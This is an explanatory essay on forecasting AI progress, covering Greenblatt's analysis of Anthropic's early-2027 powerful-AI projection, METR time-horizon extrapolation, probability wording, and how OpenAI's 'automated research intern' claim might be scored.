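Even with a clear answer, we would know little about the effect on the work. In Greenblatt's account, Anthropic employees estimated in 2025 that Claude made them only 20% to 40% faster, although AI probably wrote most of the code they committed. Amodei told Patel that the forecast had come true "at least at some places", but called it a "very weak criterion". People had wrongly taken him to mean that companies would need 90% fewer software engineers. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he notes that engineers also test software, manage computing resources and improve products.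 A good question measures what people care about, which here was probably how much faster the work got done.

### Fixing the date and the evidence

Greenblatt took "early 2027" to mean the first four months of the year but charitably allowed the first six, so his test falls at the start of July. The extra couple of months hardly weaken the test, and they remove an excuse for a missed forecast. The choice of document matters more, because the filing's "late 2026 or 2027" includes December 2027, and "as soon as" sets no end date. If powerful AI hasn't arrived by July 2027, that will show that the blog post's forecast was wrong, but it won't contradict the filing.

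Greenblatt expected AI R&D to be the easiest of his three abilities to judge, at least for people who work at AI companies. The other two could take longer, because AI would first need to learn each company's specialist knowledge. A developer might also delay releasing its best system, though he thought strong public evidence would soon appear anyway.

Employees know the most, but they have a financial interest in the answer and often can't speak freely. Outside evaluators may be a better source. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have employee-like access, as Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports. A question based on Greenblatt's first ability could then take this form:

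*By 30 June 2027, will at least one AI developer have systems able to carry out its AI research and development with only rare human involvement, at least as fast as its human researchers would without them? The answer is yes if an outside evaluator with employee-like access publishes a finding to that effect by 31 December 2027, and otherwise no.*

The six extra months allow for evidence that comes out late. The last clause covers the absence of public evidence, and it favours the sceptic because a secret success would count as a failure. A fairer rule might cancel the question if no evaluator had the necessary access. Either rule can work if both sides know it beforehand. The question covers every developer because Anthropic wrote that powerful AI would "emerge" without saying who would build it.

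### Turning words into probabilities

Greenblatt inferred Anthropic's probability from its wording. "We expect" sounded to him like more than 50%, while "could" and, in other statements, "pretty well on track" suggested a substantial chance, perhaps above 25%. He settled on about 50%. He took the sentence about the current administration to imply a roughly 80% chance by January 2029, which could fit either a 50% or a 25% chance by early 2027.

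The choice of probability affects how large the disagreement looks. A 50% forecast is about eight times Greenblatt's 6%, and a 25% forecast is about four times. The choice also determines how many points Anthropic would lose if the prediction failed.

Experts disagree about what such phrases mean even when they have written them together. Sherman Kent, who oversaw the CIA's national intelligence estimates, gives an example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 his office called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but a State Department official took the phrase to mean much lower odds. When Kent asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

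Several institutions have since published scales. For the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. American intelligence agencies use 55% to 80% and 80% to 95% for the same two phrases. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, tested how members of the public interpreted sentences from the panel's reports. Readers' estimates of the probabilities varied widely and tended to be closer to 50% than the panel intended. They also varied with readers' views on climate change, so distrust of a company may similarly affect how someone interprets its statements.

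"Highly confident" is even harder to interpret, because confidence and probability are different. In American intelligence reports, "high confidence" describes how good the evidence is. An analyst can have high confidence that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. An executive who is "highly confident" of a date probably means a high probability, but 80% and 99% would both fit.

A shadow forecaster therefore needs a published table that applies to every developer. The ranges below are one convention, and another group might reasonably choose different ones.

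| Developer's wording | Working range |
|---|---|
| "will" | 80–99% |
| "highly confident" | 80–95% |
| "we expect" | 50–85% |
| "a decent chance" | 20–50% |
| "could", "as soon as" | none, unless the developer supplies one |

The forecaster can score the developer at both ends of the range and see whether the result changes. It also helps to have several people assign the range before they see the forecaster's own number. Nobody should convert "could" to a range, because it means only that the chance isn't zero.

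Forecasters should also be careful about treating a developer's goal as a prediction. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has given March 2028 as the date for automated AI research, but he described it as an internal goal and said that the company "may be quite wrong" about its dates. Greenblatt couldn't tell how far this was a prediction. Until OpenAI gives a probability, a forecaster can publish one for the event but can't compare it with OpenAI's.

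### Recording what the projection assumes

Anthropic based the date in its filing on "current research trajectories". Amodei was more explicit in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from later in 2026, where he wrote that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws held for another year or two. Scaling laws describe how AI systems improve as developers use more computing power. The definition also contains an assumption, because Amodei's millions of copies depended on the size of the computing clusters he expected by about 2027. Anthropic quantified part of this in its filing, projecting that by 2027 training a single leading model would need about five gigawatts of power. A question writer can record that figure and check it separately.

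Developers can also change the assumptions. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and he called for companies to slow down. In November he proposed that legislation include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops each new generation of AI. Full recursive self-improvement is close to the first of Greenblatt's three abilities. If such limits take effect, AI might be able to do all of a company's AI research without any company allowing it to.

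A forecaster could make the question conditional, so that it lapses if the assumption fails. That seems fair when a government bans the work or a war destroys chip factories. It is riskier when the condition is as vague as "if scaling laws continue", because a developer that missed its date could always argue that they hadn't continued. It is better to keep the main question unconditional, since the White House received an unconditional date, and to record the assumptions next to it so that anyone can check them after a miss. A second, conditional question can cover a deliberate slowdown if the forecaster defines in advance what would count as one.

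### Milestones on the way to March 2027

If the only test is in July 2027, people will have planned around a mistaken date for more than two years if Anthropic is wrong, and the warning will come too late to be of much use if it is right. Greenblatt therefore wanted earlier events that Anthropic would expect and he would not. Anthropic had published hardly any such predictions, so he derived them by working backwards from a powerful AI that finishes training at the start of March 2027.

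He started from AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress in which a comparable system appears in September 2027. He judged that real AI in October 2025 was roughly where the scenario had been in June 2025. The scenario takes 27 months to get from that point to powerful AI, but Anthropic's date left only 17 months from October 2025. He therefore shortened every stage to about 60% of its original length, then adjusted the details by judgement.

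| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | Work AI completes more often than not |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | tasks of about 1.5 hours |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | almost 3 times | tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | about 5 times | tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | much higher | all or virtually all research engineering |
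| February 2027 | much higher | all or virtually all AI R&D |

Greenblatt's own forecast was three to four times slower. He expected December 2026 to look roughly like the March 2026 row. The two timelines would diverge within months, so events in 2026 could test both.

The task-length column is easier to check because METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, publishes each system's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the system completes at a given success rate. Greenblatt guessed that real work inside an AI company is harder than METR's test tasks and halved METR's figure, so a three-hour horizon would count as 1.5 hours. Anyone can repeat that calculation, though the halving is only a guess and may become less accurate as AI improves.

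The speed-ups are much harder to settle. Greenblatt defines a threefold speed-up as one that is worth as much to the company as having all its research engineers work three times as fast, meetings included. Companies seldom publish that number. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from a model called Claude Mythos Preview, but Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that it was unclear what the company meant by productivity.

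Output figures don't settle the matter either. METR (2026) worked out what an eightfold increase in code output could mean for Anthropic's researchers. If coding and other work can't easily replace each other, AI must have made coding at least 23 times faster, and researchers get about 2.75 times as much done overall. If more code can substitute for other work, a far smaller gain in coding speed would produce the same increase. Whoever writes a milestone therefore has to specify whether it measures code output, coding speed or the total work researchers get done.

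The path's main weakness is that a critic, rather than Anthropic, wrote it. Greenblatt assumed that Anthropic expected fairly smooth progress and shared the scenario's view of how AI would speed up its own development. Anthropic might instead have expected a late jump in progress, in which case it could miss the June milestone and still be right about March. A single path also doesn't show how likely Anthropic thought different dates were. Greenblatt points out that if Anthropic gave early 2027 a probability above 50%, it must also have thought there was a substantial chance of powerful AI before October 2026.

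So a missed milestone is evidence against Greenblatt's version of Anthropic's view, and only indirectly against the view itself. It still has some value, because almost any route to powerful AI by March 2027 would need very fast progress in 2026. It would count for much more if Anthropic had written or agreed to the milestones.

### Revisions and corrections

Both sides have shifted, though neither has clearly replaced its original forecast. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 that powerful AI could be one to two years away, or considerably further. He saw a "decent chance" of the early date and a "very strong chance" within the next few years. The one-to-two-year range ends in January 2028, well after early 2027. Relative dates like this move later each time someone repeats them, so a question writer should convert them to calendar dates at once.

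A month later, Amodei told Patel that he was 90% sure of a country of geniuses within ten years. He also had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take one to two years, or maybe one to three, which from February 2026 means between early 2027 and early 2029. He would not be surprised to be off by a year or two. If that was his view, his probability for July 2027 was probably below 50%, and Greenblatt's estimate looks a little high. But Amodei was speaking for himself, eleven months after the filing, so we can't tell from the interview what Anthropic meant in March 2025.

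The company's more recent projection is also weaker. It only calls it plausible that AI could automate or dramatically speed up research as soon as early 2027. "Plausible" is much weaker than "we expect", and a dramatic speed-up is easier to achieve than full automation. This should count as a new projection with its own question, because if it replaced the old one, Anthropic could be right in 2027 about something it hadn't originally predicted.

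Greenblatt's views also shifted. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" is software engineering) raised his probability of fully automated AI R&D by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. That is a different event with a later date, so his recorded forecast for powerful AI by early 2027 remains 6%. He had written in the November essay that he would raise that forecast to perhaps 15% if AI was following the fast path in June 2026.

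Greenblatt wrote in the essay that he hoped someone would tell him if he had misread the projection. An outside forecaster could seek corrections more formally by sending the company the draft question and proposed probability, allowing two weeks for a reply, and publishing the reply unedited. Patel got a probability from Amodei by pressing him for a date, so a direct request may work better than an open invitation. The company should be able to explain what it meant and supply its own number, but if its correction makes the projection easier to fulfil, the forecaster should publish the correction next to the saved text and score both versions. If the company doesn't answer, the forecaster's reading stands, and the record should show that the probability is the forecaster's estimate.

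## Making an outside forecast without inside information

An outside forecaster who has written the question needs a probability for it. Most get one by extending a trend, by building a model of what drives AI progress, or by averaging many people's guesses from surveys or betting markets. These methods rely mainly on public information, while developers usually know about their next models months before anyone else.

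### Extending a trend

Extrapolation needs a quantity that someone has measured in the same way for several years. In AI, forecasters rely most on METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced. It is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. METR (2026) has clarified that this differs from how long a model can work alone, since models usually finish the tasks much faster than people do.

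If the horizon doubles every d months, a starting value H₀ grows after t months to

H = H₀ × 2^(t/d).

In November 2025 the leading model on this measure, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 5 hours. December 2026 is 13 months later. With a doubling every seven months, which was METR's original estimate, the forecast is

5 × 2^(13/7) ≈ 18 hours.

With a doubling every four months, it is

5 × 2^(13/4) ≈ 48 hours.

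Two forecasters who agree on the formula and the starting point can therefore disagree about whether AI will manage two days' work or six. Past data doesn't show which of them is right, because the doubling time depends on the period measured. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a revision from January 2026, gives a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Doubling every 89 days would give a time horizon of more than 100 hours by December.

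The starting point is uncertain too. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. A forecaster who starts at the low end and assumes a doubling every seven months gets 10 hours, while one who starts at the high end and assumes a doubling every four months gets 116 hours.

A forecaster can choose the period less arbitrarily by hiding the most recent data, fitting several curves to the rest, and checking which curve comes closest to the hidden data. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, applied this test to four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. Epoch AI dates the change in its own capability index to April 2024. The test helps only once the curves have visibly diverged, and the curve that best matches the hidden data can still be wrong about the next year.

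Very short trends are the riskiest to extrapolate. Claude Mythos Preview was such a jump in April 2026 that *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* explored what would happen if the horizon now doubled every month. Eight doublings would take it from 40 hours in April to 10,240 hours by December, or about five years of full-time work. The article warned against putting much confidence in any extrapolation from so little data.

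### From a trend to a probability

A trend gives a most likely value, but a shadow forecaster often needs the probability of an outcome far from it. Greenblatt, for example, put the probability of powerful AI by early 2027 at 6%. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he extended METR's trend to the end of 2026 and estimated that AI could then complete tasks of about 16 hours. Anthropic's schedule would require AI to do virtually all research engineering by then, so Anthropic's projection could come true only if progress outpaced the trend.

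Greenblatt thought that advances large enough to break a trend happened about once a decade, which is roughly a 10% chance in any year. He gave a 15% chance that AI would make engineers more than ten times as fast by the end of 2026. Even if AI had fully automated engineering by then, he thought powerful AI by early 2027 was less likely than not. Half of 15% is 7.5%, and a tenfold speed-up is easier to reach than full automation, so these judgements imply about 6%. They are all guesses, but a reader who disagrees with one can change it and see how the answer changes.

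### Modelling the causes

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, has a computer model of what drives AI progress. Its forecasters enter how fast computing power and research staff are growing and how much AI speeds up coding. The model then calculates when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI ones. Unlike a forecast that simply extends a trend, it accounts for AI speeding up progress by helping to build better AI.

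Later in 2026 the project described a stripped-down version with three inputs: today's coding speed-up, the rate at which it is growing, and the speed-up at which companies could do without human coders. It assumes that the gain (the speed-up minus one) keeps doubling at a steady rate. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, put the speed-up at 2 times, the doubling time at five months and the finishing line at 20 times. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

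log₂(19/1) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

Anthropic's surveys of its own employees suggest a speed-up of 4 times and, after an adjustment by the project, a doubling time of about three and a half months. With those inputs the gain has to grow only from 3 to 19:

log₂(19/3) ≈ 2.7 doublings, or about 9 months.

The forecast moves by a year depending on whether the forecaster believes the surveys. Kokotajlo suspects that employees overestimate how much AI helps them, but outsiders have no good way to check. A model like this makes the disagreement easy to find, but it can't determine how much AI actually helps.

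### Asking many people

Panels can answer questions that have no trend to extend, such as whether a company will change its policy. They need clear questions and members who will put in some effort. Who joins also matters, because people who volunteer to forecast AI tend to expect a lot from it already.

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens by a set date. If the contract costs 6 cents, traders collectively put the chance at about 6%. This works best when many people trade and the settlement criteria are precise, although employees with inside knowledge may trade too. Distant dates are a problem because traders have to tie up their money. At an interest rate of 4%, even a certain dollar in three years is worth only 89 cents today, so the price can understate a high probability.

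Averaging forecasts cancels errors that point in different directions. For example, two outsiders estimated the time horizon of Mythos Preview from its scores on other tests. Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, got 16 hours. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* gives 34 hours, revised down from 40. The geometric mean is a sensible average for a quantity that grows by doubling, and here it is √(16 × 34) ≈ 23 hours. This is safer than picking one estimate at random if the truth lies between them, but if the truth is 80 hours, the average is badly wrong too, much as the average outside forecast of British inflation was in 2022.

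### How accurate outsiders have been

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked 421 people to forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. It recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Nearly three quarters reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened.

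| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
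| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasts of test scores were good, especially given how much some scores rose during the year. Forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. On Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low, some forecasters had assumed that companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores, so they were predicting the companies' behaviour as much as the technology.

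The revenue forecasts were the furthest off. The survey gave respondents an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But even from the correct figure, the doubling or tripling that many respondents expected would have brought revenue to at most about $19.2 billion, and it grew almost fivefold.

The survey also included something close to a shadow forecast. OpenAI rates its models' dangers in several categories, and respondents estimated the chance that each rating would go up. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. They gave 40% for a fourth category, persuasion, but OpenAI removed it in April 2025, so that forecast could not be checked. Epoch AI notes that another study found that superforecasters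 (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) and biology experts made the same mistake about weapons, drastically underestimating how much AI could help.

In an earlier case of excessive caution, superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament gave AI about a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it about 9%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. General forecasting skill was evidently not enough to predict this, and specialist knowledge helped only a little.

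Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who finished third of the 421 in the AI Digest survey, made ten practical predictions in mid-January for 2026. In each of five areas, she chose one task she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one she put at about 20%. In August she scored the predictions on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models.

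AI had clearly done two of the five likelier tasks. It had played Pokémon about as well as a ten-year-old and solved the hardest problem in that year's mathematical olympiad. It had probably done a third, making a simple video game. Cotra couldn't tell whether AI could plan a child's birthday party, and AI had not yet made a coherent four-minute film, though it looked close. AI had done at most one of the five harder tasks. It was producing mathematics good enough for a top journal, but perhaps could not yet write it up well enough to publish. It was still far from being able to organise a wedding.

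Cotra concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but her probabilities still look reasonable. If they were well calibrated, about four of the likelier tasks and one of the harder ones would happen by December. By August, roughly three of the likelier tasks and one of the harder ones had happened. Little more can be concluded from ten predictions that Cotra scored herself.

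The AI Futures Project has also graded itself. Early in 2026 it found that the measurable quantities in AI 2027 had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in a later update it put the figure at 70% to 90%. Progress may have sped up, but the two grades don't cover the same questions, because the project had dropped predictions whose dates had passed. Almost half of the predictions in the first exercise concerned computing power, and the result rose to about 75% when the project counted every prediction equally instead of averaging within categories first.

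### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

Several well-known forecasters moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier again. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) compares their forecasts of when AI will be able to take over coding from a leading company's best engineers, though their definitions differ slightly. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median had moved to late 2029 and that of Eli Lifland, another AI Futures Project forecaster, to early 2032. In April, their medians moved to mid-2028 and mid-2030. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had been the most cautious of the group, went from 2032 to 2031.

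New models were part of the reason. Another part was that the AI Futures Project adopted METR's revised set of tasks, on which recent progress looks faster. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from five and a half months to four, and Lifland cut his to four and a half. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered the time horizon he thought AI would need, at 80% success, from three years of human work to one. At one doubling every four months, that reduction alone moves his forecast about six months earlier.

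It is reasonable to change a forecast when the evidence changes, but a median that moves by a year or two in each direction within about a year depends heavily on the last few models. Anyone comparing it with a developer's projection has to use the version from the same date.

These forecasts are also less independent than they look. The AI Futures Project gave some weight to researchers at AI companies who kept saying that automated research was coming soon. Greenblatt also took into account the views of Amodei and others who expected powerful AI early when he arrived at his 6%. This is sensible if the aim is accuracy, since those people may know things that outsiders don't. But it makes his forecast a weaker check on Anthropic, because the forecast already includes a little of the projection it is supposed to test. A shadow forecaster could publish two numbers, one from before considering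 the developer's view and one from after.

### The time horizon as a test

Outsiders made several forecasts of the time horizon for the end of 2026, and all of them look low. Greenblatt's extrapolation gave 16 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra recalls a January median of 24 hours, with an 80% chance that the figure would be below 40. Even METR's own staff gave only a 29% chance of more than 32 hours in an informal poll that about a dozen of them answered in late 2025.

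Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR put its horizon at about 12 hours. In March METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview and measured a horizon of at least 16 hours. The model thus reached the trend's end-of-year figure about nine months early.

It is hard to say how much faster than the trend this was, because the 95% interval for the March result runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. Going from 5 hours in November to 16 in March implies a doubling about every two and a half months. The low end of the interval implies a doubling every five months, and the high end every five weeks.

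METR was running out of hard tasks. Its January set had 228, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. According to a comment under *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, adding more is difficult because earlier tasks took several researcher-years to prepare, longer ones are harder still, and most work that takes a person more than 16 hours isn't self-contained. The METR staff in the poll had expected this and gave only about a 60% chance of a comparable figure at the end of 2026.

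In November METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) note in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that required judgement. For instance, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. A forecaster who predicted only the time horizon would have been too cautious about coding and might have been too optimistic about research.

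### Greenblatt's two paths so far

Greenblatt had published two paths for 2026, his own and a faster one he built for Anthropic. On task length, the fast path did well at first. Greenblatt halves METR's figures, so 16 hours becomes 8, or one working day. The fast path reached that length in March, while his own didn't reach it until December.

Direct estimates were less impressive. Greenblatt guessed in *My picture of the present in AI* (April 2026) that Anthropic's best internal model could match an engineer who knew the code on tasks of about 5 hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared later figures from inside OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons estimated from other benchmarks. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reported for its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. This comparison doesn't directly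 test the halving, because it uses a stricter success rate than Greenblatt's and extrapolated horizons instead of measured ones, but a gap that large still suggests that halving is much too generous.

In Greenblatt's own path, engineers' speed-up reached 1.75 times in December 2026, while in the fast path it reached 1.8 times in March. He estimated that the actual speed-up at OpenAI and Anthropic was 1.4 times at the start of the year and 1.6 times by the start of April. That was a little behind the fast path but already close to his own year-end figure. He was assessing his own forecast, without access to either company's data.

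The best experiment since then, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), compares two AI models. Researchers randomly assigned participants to Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of their own working time to make a training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. If Opus 4.6 already made engineers 1.6 times as fast, Fable 5 would make them about 2.9 times as fast (1.6 × 1.8), close to the fast path's figure for June. But this was a pilot with one easily measured task, the kind on which AI helps most, and Greenblatt's 1.6 wasn't an estimate for Opus 4.6 alone.

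METR also examined Anthropic from inside, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. METR estimated that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on well-specified tasks at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean AI was speeding up progress by roughly 70%.

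That effect is surprisingly large. Greenblatt estimated in 2025 that engineers would have to work ten times as fast to speed up AI progress by about 70%, and even the fast path had them working only five times as fast in September. AI may be helping with much more than engineering, his estimate may be wrong, or something else may explain part of the acceleration.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues for the last of these. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so a company whose researchers become more productive will probably buy more of it. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

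(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45.

To make progress 1.9 times as fast by adding only labour, a company would need about 3.2 times as much labour. If computing power grows at the same rate as labour, the company would need only 1.9 times as much of each. According to Tadepalli, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

Greenblatt's own path now looks too slow, at least for tasks with clear answers. The evidence for the fast path is much weaker. On that path, AI was supposed to be doing virtually all research engineering by December, which is hard to reconcile with the short internal horizons Naam reports.

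### What developers know first

Developers can see models that outsiders can't. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, reports that Anthropic's latest charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. An outsider who extended the trend in early December using only released models would have started from an old data point.

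The charts also show pretraining loss, a better forecasting tool than most outsiders have had. It measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, and lower is better. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after that stage. He published Anthropic's curve two weeks after Pachocki published OpenAI's. Outsiders can now extend both curves, but Kaplan notes that companies rarely share such data, and the two companies could stop sharing it at any time.

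Without inside figures, outsiders have to work from things like the size of data centres. In April Greenblatt estimated how much computation had gone into training Mythos. He started with an Amazon data centre that could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁷ operations a month, and supposed that Anthropic had used a third of it for three months at 30% efficiency:

1.7 × 10²⁷ × ⅓ × 3 × 0.3 ≈ 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

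His first guess had been twice as high. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote in December that people often overestimate the computing power used to train the company's models, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that the largest models could be exceptions to "most", so Greenblatt may have been right about Mythos.

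The error still matters for forecasts. If Anthropic got the same results with less computing power than outsiders thought, its methods were more efficient than they realized. A forecaster who expected a chip shortage to hold the company back would have been too pessimistic about its progress.

Inside access can also change an assessment of a developer's safety. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that automates research. METR had access to private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. An outsider with only the public version of Anthropic's report would have had much less basis for that judgement.

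But inside data doesn't remove all the uncertainty. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were significantly uncertain about it too. Even the published part of the assessment was news to outsiders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that it persuaded many people to expect powerful AI sooner. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement.)

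### Which questions suit outsiders

Outsiders forecast best when someone else regularly measures the outcome, the result is less than about a year away, and the test is still hard enough to measure further improvement. The AI Digest forecasts of benchmark scores met all three conditions. In January 2026, the time horizon met the first two, but its test was already becoming too easy.

Outsiders are weakest when the answer depends on what a company has already built or decided, such as the release date of a model that has finished training. They can extrapolate from the company's past behaviour, but an employee may already know the answer. Revenue has also been hard to forecast, in this case because it grew much faster than almost anyone expected.

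For dates several years away, the developer's advantage is probably smaller. Knowing about the next two models helps only a little if the event is ten models away. Nobody has good data on the last steps to automated research, and the forecasts of Kokotajlo and Lifland, who share a forecasting model and most of their evidence, still differ by about two years. An outsider can reasonably compete with the developer on these dates, but should give a wide range.

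Sometimes a forecaster can replace a hidden quantity with a public one. Few outsiders can estimate how much AI now speeds up research at Anthropic, but they can forecast the figure METR would report if it repeated its assessment in a year. They can start from 1.9 and the published range of 1.1 to 2.9, which *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives for different ways of analysing the data.

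## Settling and scoring the rival forecasts

Someone has to decide what happened before a forecast can be scored. The best test case so far is OpenAI's goal of an "automated research intern". The company set a date for it almost a year ahead and announced in the target month that it had met the goal.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI described its plan in a livestream on 28 October 2025, transcribed in *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A* (2025). Pachocki said the company was planning for "quite capable" AI research interns by September 2026, which would use a lot of computing power and "meaningfully accelerate our researchers". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the date plausible but recalled that the company had missed earlier goals "miserably". In a written summary, quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal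 for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, Altman wrote that the company aimed to run the systems on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. The Information called Pachocki's statement a "very specific prediction", but neither man said what an intern would have to be able to do.

Pachocki gave some of the detail in March 2026, when a podcast host asked him how OpenAI would know it had reached the milestone. He distinguished an intern from a full researcher by how long each can work on its own and how specific its instructions have to be (The Transcript Desk, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*). An intern could test a particular technical idea, for example. Pachocki didn't expect a system that year that could simply be told to improve the models. The same month, Heaven (2026) reported in *OpenAI is throwing everything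 into building a fully automated researcher* that the intern would handle tasks that take a person a few days.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Heaven had reported the "few days" part of this definition six months earlier, so OpenAI didn't invent it at the last minute. The definition is also clearer than the October 2025 wording. But Pachocki had originally talked about making researchers faster, and the new definition covers only what the system can do. An AI system could complete three-day tasks without saving anyone time if checking its work also took three days. OpenAI reported that its researchers were contributing code faster and running more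 experiments, but it didn't say how much faster research as a whole had become or how many GPUs the intern used.

Gear Live (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade. The grade could still be right, so the evidence is worth examining.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, the figure that drew most attention. It measures how long the agents ran, in units of eight hours, though Kahn described it as more than three days of research output, and Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, noted that it may sound like three additional researchers. Ten agents that each spend a workday on the same dead end add ten agent-workdays without producing any research. Spending figures don't measure research output either. The median researcher used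 more than $600 of computing a day by mid-August, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, later reported bills of up to $23,000 a day.

The success rates are better evidence. OpenAI had an AI system review researchers' sessions with coding agents, judge whether each task had succeeded, and estimate how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention. This doesn't contradict the announcement, because the definition allows for human direction. Eight hours is only one working day, though, and the bigger gap is that OpenAI's text gives no success or intervention figure for tasks of a few days.

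OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which can make a large difference to the success rate. Suppose 40 out of 100 tasks succeed, 20 fail and 40 are unclear. The success rate is 67% among the clear cases, but the true rate for all 100 could be from 40% to 80%.

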